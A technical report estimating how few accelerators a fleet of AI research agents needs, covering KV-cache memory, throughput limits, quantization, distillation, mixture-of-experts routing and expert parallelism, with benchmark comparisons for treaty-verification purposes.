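# How distillation, quantization and sparse mixture-of-experts models reduce the hardware an AI agent fleet needs

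## What one research agent costs in accelerators

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It writes a request to a tool (run this program, search for this paper), receives the result, and continues until it finishes the task. A research agent works on research tasks, such as testing a change to a training method. The model runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work with their own fast memory, such as Nvidia's H100. Three techniques can reduce the number of accelerators needed to run a fleet, meaning hundreds of research agents at the same time. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Quantization stores a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in fewer bits. Sparse mixture-of-experts models hold many weights but use only a small share of them for each piece of text.

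Proposed international agreements on advanced AI would restrict research as well as hardware, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats the automation of AI research as likely. The drafters of such agreements therefore need to know how small a working fleet of agents can be. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets its threshold for covered clusters at the capacity of 16 H100s.

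### What happens when an agent runs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the accelerator reads weights from its fast memory and multiplies them by the numbers that represent the text so far. The model first reads its input in a stage called *prefill*, when the accelerator can process all the input tokens in parallel. It then writes its output in a stage called *decode*, one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Every output token needs another pass through the weights.

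For each token it has read or written, the model also stores numbers called keys and values, which it reuses for later tokens so that the accelerator need not process the whole text again. This store, the *KV cache*, is the agent's context memory. Its size is the number of key and value entries per token in one layer, multiplied by the number of layers, the length of the text in tokens and the bytes per entry (Erdil, 2025, *Inference Economics of Language Models*). For Kimi K2.6, a model with one trillion parameters (weights), Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the cache at about 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, or 35 kB per token. An agent with 128,000 tokens of text would then need about 4.5 GB. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache, and models without such compression need far more. Its weights take 500 GB at 4 bits each, but all the agents on a system share one copy of them, while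 each agent has its own cache.

An agent's text grows with every turn because each tool result is added to it. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth by running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on two open models of about 30 billion parameters. Most setups averaged 12 to 62 turns per task, and on one set of software engineering tasks the text reached 69,000 to 80,000 tokens on average. The agent sends the full text back to the model at each turn, but 85% to 99.5% of the input tokens were already in the server's cache, so only the new tool results needed prefill. Decode took 91% to 99% of the model's time.

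In the traces of Yuan and colleagues, the raw input was 54 to 560 times as long as the output, but the newly added input was only 1.5 to 7.3 times as long. Published throughput figures often use the raw count. vLLM (2026), a widely used open-source project for serving models, reports 83,000 tokens a second per chip, including cached input, for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a system of 12 Nvidia GB300 chips serving 256 agent sessions at once. The median request in the benchmark had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. If that is typical, each chip generated only about 260 output tokens a second, and dividing 83,000 by an agent's writing speed would overestimate the number of agents each chip can serve by a factor of several hundred. All speeds in the formulas below are therefore in output tokens.

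### The two limits on a fleet

Let a fleet have A agents. It needs enough accelerators to satisfy both of these conditions:

- Memory: at least (W + A·k) / m accelerators
- Speed: at least A·d / t accelerators

W is the size of the weights, k the context memory of one agent, and m the memory of one accelerator, which is 80 GB for an H100. In the second line, d is the number of output tokens a second that one agent writes, and t, the throughput per accelerator, is the number of output tokens a second that one accelerator delivers across all the agents it serves. The larger of the two results, rounded up, is the number of accelerators the system needs. With very few agents, the memory condition is close to W/m, a *memory floor* that running fewer agents cannot lower. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) reached this floor in *AgentX* with Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters do not fit on a single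 server of Nvidia's B200 chips.

Memory needs its own condition because a system can run out of it while its arithmetic units are mostly idle. In *Heterogeneous Computing*, Zhao and Liu (2026) make this point about agents. They count each request's memory as its own cache plus its share of the weights, and note that a coding agent's context can quickly reach 300,000 tokens.

The throughput t is harder to estimate than the other quantities because it depends on how many agents share a pass through the weights. In Erdil's model, a pass takes as long as the slower of two jobs, reading the necessary bytes from memory or doing the arithmetic. Reading the weights takes the same time however many agents share the pass, but the arithmetic grows with each agent in the batch. An H100 reads at most 3.3 TB a second and performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so for an ordinary dense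 model and short texts, the two jobs take equally long at a batch of about 300 agents. Up to that point, each added agent raises t and barely slows the others. Beyond it, t stays flat and every agent slows down.

Long texts also lower t, since the accelerator has to read each agent's cache at every step. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if every request carried 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000 tokens, and 500 million with 128,000. That is roughly 5,900, 1,800 and 150 tokens a second per chip. When comparing two ways to shrink a model, it is therefore best to hold context length, batch size and the speed of each agent fixed.

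### The reference agent

The *reference agent* in this section writes 20 output tokens a second, averaged over the day, or about 1.7 million tokens a day. This rate is an assumption, and real agents vary widely around it, but several figures suggest that it has the right order of magnitude. From reported usage, Epoch AI estimates about 1 million output tokens per employee per day at Meta, and about 5 million for an Apple engineer who spends the maximum daily allowance at the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* reports that GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. It puts a human's own thinking at about 240,000 tokens in a working day.

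The vLLM measurement gives a rougher check. If each chip in it generated about 260 tokens a second, 12 chips shared by 256 sessions would give each session about 12 tokens a second.

An agent's average speed is lower than the speed at which it writes, because it also waits for its tools. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) sets 20 tokens a second as the slowest acceptable tier for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that is the speed while the model writes. In the traces of Yuan and colleagues, tools took 2% to 29% of the running time, so a reference agent that spent 29% of its time on tools would have to write at about 28 tokens a second to average 20. An H100 can manage that even with its memory full. It needs about 24 milliseconds to read all 80 GB once, which would allow up to 41 tokens a second for each agent, or about 31 at the three quarters of peak bandwidth that Erdil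 assumes in practice.

Doubling d doubles the number of accelerators that speed requires and leaves the memory floor where it was.

### A worked case

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters at 8 bits each, so W is 1,000 GB. Suppose also that each H100 delivers 1,000 output tokens a second, a round number chosen for illustration, ignoring the context memory k for now. The weights alone need 1,000/80 = 12.5 accelerators, rounded up to 13, even for a single agent. Those 13 deliver 13,000 tokens a second, enough for 650 reference agents. Up to that number, memory determines the size of the system, so adding agents requires no more hardware. Beyond it, speed is the limit, and every 50 additional agents need one more accelerator.

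Storing the same weights at 4 bits reduces W to 500 GB and the minimum number of accelerators to 7. If t stays at 1,000, those 7 can serve 350 agents. If the smaller weights also let each accelerator run twice as fast, the 7 can serve 700 agents.

| Agents | 8 bits, t = 1,000 | 4 bits, t = 1,000 | 4 bits, t = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| 350 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| 650 | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
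| 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

In the middle columns, halving the bits nearly halves the hardware a small fleet needs, but it saves nothing for a fleet of 650 or more unless t also rises. A group with few chips will therefore value the technique quite differently from a group with many.

The simple case underestimates the hardware needed because it ignores k. With Kimi K2.6's cache and 8,000 tokens of text per agent, k is 0.28 GB, and 650 agents need 15 accelerators instead of 13. With 128,000 tokens each, they need 49, and the real number would be higher because t would also fall. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) reports that 40 simultaneous coding-agent sessions exceed the 80 GB of memory on a single H100.

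A server with too many agents keeps running but gets slower. Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents on a server with two H100s from 15 to 20 to 25, using Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. With 15 agents, 99% of the input came from the cache and each agent received 30 tokens a second. With 20, only 17% came from the cache, because the server kept evicting text that it would need again a few turns later, and each agent received 17 tokens a second. With 25, each agent received 10. Total output fell from about 450 tokens a second with 15 agents to about 260 with 25. Serving software such as vLLM can reduce the slowdown by moving the caches of waiting agents to the server's ordinary memory, though the transfers take time. This doesn't work for the model's weights, because decode reads them constantly.

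### Which term each technique changes

Quantization cuts W directly. It may also raise t, because the accelerator reads fewer bytes of weights in each pass, but the gain is smaller when arithmetic or reading long caches takes most of the time.

A sparse mixture-of-experts model raises t compared with a dense model of the same total size, because the accelerator does arithmetic only for the active parameters, those a given token uses. The floor does not change, because all the parameters must stay in memory in case the next token uses them.

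Distillation replaces the model with a smaller one, the student. This lowers W and raises t, and usually shrinks the cache too, because a smaller model tends to have fewer layers. Distillation saves more hardware than quantization or sparse mixture-of-experts, and a small enough student would fit on one chip. However, the student may not be able to do the research.

### The cost of a solved task

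If agents that use less hardware fail more often, accelerator-hours per solved task is a better measure than accelerators per agent. If an attempt uses c accelerator-hours and succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts until the first success is 1/p, so a solved task takes c/p accelerator-hours on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) defines the same ratio in dollars. A technique that cuts c to a tenth saves hardware only if p stays above a tenth of its original value. If p is 0, the ratio is infinite, because no number of attempts will solve the task.

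The most economical model depends on the task. Erol and colleagues compared models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that small ones were the most economical on basic arithmetic problems. On hard competition mathematics, reasoning models cost less per correct answer, despite their higher price per token.

Both limits affect c. On the 8-bit system above, an attempt that writes one million tokens uses about 0.28 accelerator-hours when 650 agents share the 13 accelerators. If one agent runs alone, the same attempt occupies all 13 for almost 14 hours, or about 180 accelerator-hours. A fleet far below the size at which speed becomes the limit uses more accelerator-hours per task because it still needs enough accelerators to hold the model in memory.

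The formula c/p holds only if retries are independent of one another and someone can check whether an attempt succeeded. Independence fails when tasks differ in difficulty and a single average p is used for all of them. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks succeed with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, so the average is 0.5 and c/p predicts a cost of 2c per completed task. That is correct for one attempt per task, but nine tenths of the tasks that remain after the first round are hard ones. Retrying each failed task once raises the share of completed tasks from 50% to 59% and the average cost per task from c to 1.5c, so the cost per completed task rises to about 2.5c.

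Huang reanalysed repeated runs of the coding agent OpenHands with GPT-5 on 500 software repair tasks. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. Each completion that the fourth attempt added cost about $10. Switching to another model may not help much either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on 280 chains of 20 successive requests. When two models both failed in a chain, they first failed on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been independent. On 19 of the chains, no model succeeded in any of its eight attempts.

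Open-ended research probably suffers more from this than software repair does, because its tasks range more widely from routine to nearly impossible. But Huang's calculation assumes the agent starts over after each failure. An agent that learns from its failed experiments, as a researcher does, may do better than c/p implies.

Checking is the harder condition to meet, because few research results come with tests that pass or fail, as software repairs do. Deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion may take a second agent, a rerun or a human expert, all of which belong in c. Unreliable checks also hurt weak models more than strong ones. Suppose a checker accepts every true result and one in ten false ones. Then 91% of accepted results are true if the agent is right half the time, but only 53% are if it is right one time in ten, and later work will also build on the 47% that are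 false.

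## Sparse experts: computing each token with a few of the parameters

The largest open models of 2026, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are sparse mixture-of-experts models. They compute each token with only some of their weights, whereas a dense model uses all of them. Each attempt at a task therefore takes less arithmetic and, in a large enough fleet, fewer accelerator-hours.

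### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which separately transforms each token's vector (the list of numbers that represents the token at that point). In a dense model the feed-forward part is a single network, while in a mixture-of-experts model it consists of many smaller networks, called *experts*, and a small matrix, called the *router*, that selects a few of them for each token.

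DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each layer has 384 experts for the router to choose from, and a token uses 6 of them. There is also one shared expert per layer, which every token uses. A token goes through the layer as follows:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector, which has 7,168 numbers, by a matrix and obtains one score for each of the 384 experts.
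2. The layer keeps the 6 highest scores and ignores the other 378 experts.
3. It converts the 6 scores into mixing weights that add up to 1.
4. The 6 experts and the shared expert process the vector, and the layer adds up their outputs, after multiplying those of the 6 by their mixing weights.

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula for the third step. The mixing weight of a chosen expert i is exp(s_i) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all the chosen experts, where s is the score. Two chosen experts with scores of 2 and 1 would have weights of 0.73 and 0.27. DeepSeek computes its scores with a somewhat different function. The first three layers of V4-Pro use a fixed rule instead of scores, assigning experts according to which word or piece of a word the token is.

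Every layer has its own router and its own 384 experts, so one token uses 366 of the model's 23,424 routed experts.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others receive too little training to be useful. When the experts are spread over many accelerators, the whole system also has to wait for the accelerator with the busiest experts. Developers therefore add a balancing rule during training. The older kind adds a penalty to the training objective that grows when the load is uneven, as in the models that Nakamura and colleagues trained. A newer kind adds a bias to each expert's score before the top few are chosen. After each training step, the software raises the bias of experts that received too few tokens and lowers the bias of those that received too many. DeepSeek changes the bias in steps of 0.001 and adds a very weak penalty to prevent extreme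 imbalance within a single text. For Kimi K3, which chooses 16 of 896 experts, Moonshot AI dropped the stepwise corrections and sets the allocation directly from the distribution of the router's scores, according to its announcement of the model, *Kimi K3* (2026).

Routing also makes training less stable. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's training error to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. One of its remedies, choosing the experts with a slightly older copy of the model, slows training by about 20% while it is on, so DeepSeek used it only after a jump. A group that downloads the finished model avoids these training problems.

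### Total and active parameters

The total and active parameter counts in the table come from *DeepSeek-V4*, the *Kimi K3* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025) technical reports, and *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total / active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
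| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| A.X K1 | 519 billion | 33 billion | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is in the same row as K3 because it is K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

The accelerator does one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, so V4-Pro needs about 98 billion operations per token. A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need 3.2 trillion, or 33 times as many. An H100 can do 10^15 operations a second, so arithmetic alone would limit one chip to about 10,000 tokens a second with V4-Pro, enough for 510 reference agents, and about 310 with the dense model, enough for 16. Measured throughput is much lower than these limits.

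Since a token uses 6 of 384 experts, one might expect a ratio of 64. It is only 33 because the rest of the model is not sparse. Erdil writes the active parameters as

N_active = N_attention + N_feedforward / s + N_unembedding

where s is the number of experts divided by the number chosen, here 64, and the unembedding is the last block of weights, which turns a vector into probabilities for the next token. An expert in V4-Pro consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072, or 66 million weights. The routed experts together hold about 1.55 trillion, nearly the whole model, and a token uses 24 billion of these. The shared experts add 4 billion, and attention and everything else account for the remaining 21 billion. Choosing 3 experts instead of 6 would cut the arithmetic by only a quarter.

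The same diminishing return appears in a small model, Mellum2, which was designed to fit on a single H100 and has 64 experts per layer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that with 2 active experts instead of 8, the model did a quarter of the expert arithmetic but was only about 1.5 times as fast. Long contexts reduce the speedup further, because attention takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer and sparse experts don't reduce that arithmetic.

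Another way to save arithmetic is to make each expert smaller. Kimi K3 compresses each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the experts process it, which halves the size of every expert. *LatentMoE* (2026) tested designs of this type and found that compression of up to four times did not reduce quality if the model had more experts. In a model with 16 billion total and 2 billion active parameters, fourfold compression lowered quality significantly unless the number of experts also rose fourfold. The method therefore reduces active parameters but leaves the total about the same.

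### How many experts a batch of agents touches

For small fleets, reading the weights takes longer than doing the arithmetic. In each pass, the accelerators must read every expert that at least one agent's token uses.

Erdil estimates how many experts that is. A given token skips a given expert with probability 1 − 1/s. All b tokens in a batch skip it with probability (1 − 1/s)^b. With n experts in a layer, the expected number that the batch touches is therefore

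n · (1 − (1 − 1/s)^b)

For V4-Pro, n is 384 and s is 64:

| Agents in the batch | Experts read per layer | Share of the 384 | Experts read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2% | 6.0 |
| 16 | 86 | 22% | 5.3 |
| 64 | 244 | 64% | 3.8 |
| 256 | 377 | 98% | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 384 | 100% | 0.4 |

A single agent reads only 2% of the experts, so it could write very fast. But this saves no hardware, because the other 98% still take up memory and a reference agent has no use for the extra speed. With 256 agents, the accelerators read nearly every expert in every pass, as they would for a dense model. The reading per token, in the last column, falls as the batch grows, but slowly at first because the agents mostly use different experts. With 64 agents, each token still requires nearly two thirds as much expert reading as it would for an agent running alone.

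A sparse model therefore needs many agents to benefit from doing less arithmetic. With a dense model, about 300 agents are enough to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. Suppose 300 agents share V4-Pro at 16 bits per weight, which fills 40 H100s. Reading all the weights takes about 24 milliseconds, the same as for a dense model of 1.6 trillion parameters, and the arithmetic takes less than one millisecond. V4-Pro then delivers the same number of tokens a second as the dense model, and its arithmetic units are idle about 97% of the time. Keeping them busy would require a batch 33 times as large, or about 10,000 agents. The context memory of that many agents would need many more accelerators, so real systems get only part of the saving.

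The formula assumes that all experts are equally likely to be used and that tokens are routed independently. Real routing is less even, particularly in a fleet whose agents all do similar work, such as writing training code. Uneven routing lowers the number of experts that a batch uses, so the formula gives an upper limit. It also gives the most-used experts more work, and if those are on one accelerator, the other accelerators have to wait for it. Erdil notes that the shared expert is an exception, since every batch reads it.

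### Which dense model to compare with

Even with a very large fleet, the factor of 33 overstates the saving, because it compares V4-Pro with a dense model of equal size. The relevant comparison for a group choosing a model is with a dense model that does the work equally well, which would probably need far fewer than 1.6 trillion parameters.

Training a dense model of that size on the same text would also take 33 times as much computation. Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token, so DeepSeek used about 10^25 operations to train V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. With that many operations, the dense model could be trained on only about one trillion tokens, or 0.6 per parameter. Under the *Chinchilla* rule, a widely used guide to dividing training computation between model size and amount of text for dense models, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. For 10^25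 operations, that means a dense model of about 280 billion parameters trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. Such a model would need nearly six times as much arithmetic per token as V4-Pro.

Studies of smaller models suggest that V4-Pro is better than this dense model, at least at predicting text, though calculation alone cannot settle it. For *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple trained mixture-of-experts models with different sizes and shares of inactive experts, and fitted a curve to the results. With a fixed amount of training computation, sparser models had lower loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters. Each token therefore took less computation, so the sparse models could also train on more text.

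However, when Abnar and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters as well as the training budget, small models had a best level of sparsity, beyond which too few parameters were active. That level rose with model size, and above a certain size more sparsity always helped. It fell as the training budget grew, because more compute allows a model to use more of its weights for each token.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) repeated the exercise at Amazon in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, using models of up to 79 billion total and 2.7 billion active parameters. Loss at a fixed number of training operations again kept falling as sparsity rose, up to the sparsest designs that the data covered, which left 98.5% of their parameters inactive. They found a best level of sparsity only when they accounted for what a real cluster can deliver. Very sparse models spend more time moving tokens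 between accelerators and start many small computations, each with some overhead. On a cluster of four B200 servers running for five days, designs with more than 96% of their parameters inactive could not complete the training that the formula prescribed. The best design was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest design's. V4-Pro and Kimi K3, which were trained on much larger clusters, leave 97% and 96% of their parameters inactive.

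If these trends hold at V4-Pro's size, a dense model that predicts text equally well would have between 280 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. It would need about 6 to 33 times as much arithmetic per token as V4-Pro. The low end is less certain than it looks, because text prediction is a poor measure of the skills that research needs.

### Sparsity and reasoning

Nakamura and colleagues (ICLR 2026) designed their experiments to separate those skills from text prediction. They trained a family of 16-layer models on the same 125 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, scientific literature and a little code. They varied the models' width, the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number active per token (2 to 16). They tested each model on four benchmarks. They classed TriviaQA (trivia questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a text) as memorization, and GSM8K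 and GSM-Plus (school word problems) as mathematical reasoning.

Adding experts without changing how many were active always lowered the training loss and improved the memorization scores. Scores on the mathematics problems improved up to a point and then got worse, even though the loss was still falling.

Among models with the same number of active parameters, and so the same arithmetic per token, the sparser ones were better at memorization whatever their size. In mathematics, the sparser models did better when there were few active parameters, but the denser ones did better when there were many. Nakamura and colleagues found the same reversal on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, with models they had trained mostly on Python code.

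At equal total parameters, models that used more experts per token were consistently better at reasoning. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, which corresponds to a model of roughly 6 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that reasoning may need more computation per token. It may also need more training per weight, and a large set of experts spreads that training too thinly.

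Giving the models more attempts did not remove the decline. Nakamura and colleagues had each model answer every GSM8K problem 128 times and took the most common answer. All the models improved, but those with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. As the number of attempts grew, the gap gradually narrowed for models with 8 active experts and widened for models with 2. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems did not close the gap either. Doubling the number of active experts after training sometimes helped on a single attempt, but the original setting was best with repeated sampling. A group that downloads a sparse model therefore has to accept the balance its developer chose.

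Abnar and colleagues saw a weaker version of the effect. At equal loss, sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, but not on tests of world knowledge, language understanding or common sense. They suspected the sparser models did too little computation per token, and found that writing out intermediate steps helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters. The Mellum2 developers chose 8 active experts of 64, which scored better than sparser versions but ran more slowly.

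It is unclear how far this applies to V4-Pro. It was trained on about 21 tokens per total parameter, close to the best ratio for reasoning in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, and Kimi K2 on about 16, so by that measure neither is much too sparse for reasoning. But the measure comes from models several hundred times smaller, and it depends on the kind of text. When Nakamura and colleagues trained one of their models on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion, its TriviaQA score rose from 28% to 54% but its GSM8K score only from 32% to 36%, probably because most of the added text was ordinary web pages. They also expect the best design for reasoning to become sparser with more training data.

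### What the extra parameters buy

Developers add inactive parameters mainly to store more knowledge. A.X K1's developers chose 519 billion total parameters to store as much knowledge as their hardware allowed. Before post-training, V4-Pro scored 55% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, against 30% for V4-Flash. Its lead was smaller on the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, at 64.5% to 57.4%. V4-Pro also has nearly four times as many active parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inactive ones.

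A research agent with a search tool can look up some of the facts its model lacks, but searching takes extra tokens and time, and the agent still needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing. A chatbot without tools benefits more from a large store of facts.

A small fleet can need more hardware for a sparse model than for a dense one, because the extra parameters take up memory. At 8 bits per weight, V4-Pro needs 20 H100s just to hold its weights. A dense model with 280 billion parameters, the size that would have suited V4-Pro's training budget, needs 4. Suppose the two models were equally good, the agents' contexts took up no memory, and each H100 worked at its arithmetic limit. An H100 could then serve about 90 reference agents with the dense model, so a fleet of 500 would need 6 H100s, against 20 for V4-Pro. The two models would need equal hardware at about 1,800 agents, and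 V4-Pro would need less for larger fleets. Under the same assumptions, V4-Pro could serve about 10,000 agents on its 20 H100s.

V4-Pro is probably the better model, and no one has released a dense model of that size trained in the same way. A group with a few hundred agents might still prefer a smaller or less sparse model, because most of V4-Pro's savings in arithmetic would go unused. DeepSeek reduces the memory needed by storing the routed experts at 4 bits per weight, which lowers the minimum from 20 H100s to about 10.

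## How many accelerators a sparse model needs in practice

No single accelerator can hold the largest sparse models. V4-Pro's weights take up about 800 GB with the experts at 4 bits, while Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 chips have only 192 GB and 288 GB of memory. Operators split the model across a group of chips, usually more than the weights require. In a large group, each chip holds fewer experts and applies each one to more tokens. This reduces the time spent reading weights, which would otherwise cancel most of what a sparse model saves in arithmetic.

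### Spreading the experts over a group of chips

In *expert parallelism*, each chip in a group stores different experts and applies them to tokens from the whole group. Suppose 32 GB200 chips serve 2,048 agents with V4-Pro, which is 64 per chip. The routed experts take 775 GB at 4 bits, and each chip reads its memory at 8 TB a second. The operator could run four copies of the model on 8 chips each, or one copy on all 32.

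| | Four groups of 8 | One group of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer on each chip | 48 | 12 |
| Expert weights on each chip | 97 GB | 24 GB |
| Time to read them once | 12 ms | 3 ms |
| Tokens per expert in each pass | 8 | 32 |

Each chip does the same amount of arithmetic in either group, but in the larger one it spends a quarter as much time reading weights and has 73 GB more room for the agents' context memory. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) make the same argument in *InferenceX v2* for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. A group of 32 chips reads one copy of the weights in each pass, whereas five groups of 8 read five.

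### One layer, step by step

With expert parallelism, a token goes through a mixture-of-experts layer as follows:

1. Each chip is the home of some of the agents. It holds their context memory, does the attention part of the layer for their newest tokens, and runs the router.
2. The home chip sends a copy of each token's vector to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Engineers call this exchange the *dispatch*.
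3. Each chip runs its experts on all the tokens that have arrived from the group.
4. The chips send their results back to each token's home chip, which adds them up using the mixing weights. This is the *combine*.

Every chip exchanges data with every other chip twice per layer, so V4-Pro's 61 layers require 122 exchanges for each pass.

One vector in V4-Pro takes up 14 kB at 16 bits per number. In each layer, a chip sends out six copies of a token's vector and six results come back, so over 61 layers it sends about 10.5 MB for every token it produces. Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink connections carry 900 GB a second per chip in the GB200 generation, enough for about 86,000 tokens a second. Between servers, the usual Ethernet or InfiniBand links carry 50 GB a second, enough for about 4,800 tokens a second per chip, which is less than half of what the arithmetic units of an H100 could deliver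 with V4-Pro.

In the example above, suppose the group of 32 consists of four 8-chip servers. Three quarters of the copies then travel over the slow links between servers, and the exchanges take about 10 ms per pass, which is more than the 9 ms of reading time the larger group saves. Serving software can overlap part of the exchange with computation, but even with perfect overlap a pass would take 10 ms, against 12 ms for the separate groups of 8. If all 32 chips are on NVLink, the exchanges take less than 1 ms.

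However, the links between servers do not have to be as fast as NVLink. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving*, modelled 64 H100s running DeepSeek-V3, and their model matched real measurements to within 10%. When each user received fewer than about 17 tokens a second and texts were short, links of 150 GB a second did nearly as well as the H100's NVLink at 450 GB a second. Links of 50 GB a second were too slow for the software to hide the time spent exchanging data. Networks that connect chips directly, without switches, gave 21% to 56% more throughput for the same money than NVLink-style networks. But the NVLink-style network had the highest throughput per chip in every case, which matters more to a group with a limited number of chips.

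### Racks against 8-chip servers

The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open benchmark that repeatedly tests serving software on close to 1,000 chips. Its *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares a rack of 72 GB200 chips, all linked by NVLink, with B200 servers, which link only 8 chips that way. Both systems ran R1 at 4 bits in May 2026, with inputs and outputs of 1,024 tokens each and separate chips for prefill and decode. Both used speculative decoding, in which the model drafts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass. The throughput figures count input and output tokens together, so about half of each figure is output.

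| Tokens a second per user | GB200 rack, tokens a second per chip | B200 servers, tokens a second per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 60 | 11,017 | 9,185 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

The rack's 4.4-fold advantage applies when each user receives 125 tokens a second, about six times the average speed of the reference agent. At 25 tokens a second, the advantage is only 15%. Low speeds allow large batches, so even a group of 8 chips applies each expert to many tokens before reading the next one. At very high speeds, the batches are so small that the slower links can carry the traffic. The rack has a large advantage only between these extremes, where the B200 servers kept to groups of 8 and the rack could use groups of up to 32.

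Memory capacity also matters with a larger model. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two kinds of 72-chip rack running V4-Pro, also at 4 bits and in May 2026. The inputs had 8,192 tokens and the outputs 1,024, and neither system used speculative decoding. Both racks' chips read memory and exchange data at the same speeds, but the GB300 has 1.5 times the memory.

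| Tokens a second per user | GB200, tokens a second per chip | GB300, tokens a second per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8,835 | 10,608 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 7,283 | 9,401 | 1.29 |
| 25 | 2,846 | 7,208 | 2.53 |
| 27 | 2,189 | 6,182 | 2.83 |
| 36 | 1,376 | 2,036 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 649 | 941 | 1.45 |

At 27 tokens a second per user, the GB300's extra memory lets it serve more than 3,000 requests at once on 32 decode chips in groups of 16. The GB200 has no equivalent arrangement, and its nearest results are for 256 or 512 requests.

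One ninth of these tokens are output. At 20 tokens a second per user, a GB200 therefore writes about 810 output tokens a second, enough for 40 reference agents, and a GB300 about 1,040, enough for 52. But an agent that often waits for its tools may have to write at about 28 tokens a second to average 20. At that speed, a GB200 can serve only about 11 agents and a GB300 about 32, so the faster writing speed can more than triple the number of GB200s a fleet needs.

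The benchmark does not reuse cached text, so the chips process 8 new input tokens for each output token. Yuan and colleagues measured a slightly lower ratio for real agents, but real agents also have much longer texts, which lowers throughput. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports a peak of 97,619 tokens a second per chip on recorded coding-agent sessions, using 8-chip B300 servers. Nearly all of those tokens were cached input. The median request in Quilici and colleagues' V4-Pro runs had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. If that ratio holds for the SemiAnalysis sessions, each chip generated roughly 460 output tokens a second at its peak, enough for 23 reference agents.

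Racks also had a smaller advantage on this agent traffic. With MiniMax M3, a sparse model of 432 billion parameters, Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary B200 and B300 servers delivered more per dollar than the racks. The best results came from B300s in pairs. None of the best arrangements used expert parallelism for decode, probably because too few agents shared each copy of the model to keep all the experts evenly busy. The alternative, *tensor parallelism*, gives every chip a slice of every expert, so the chips always have equal work but have to combine partial results at every layer.

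### Results on the H100

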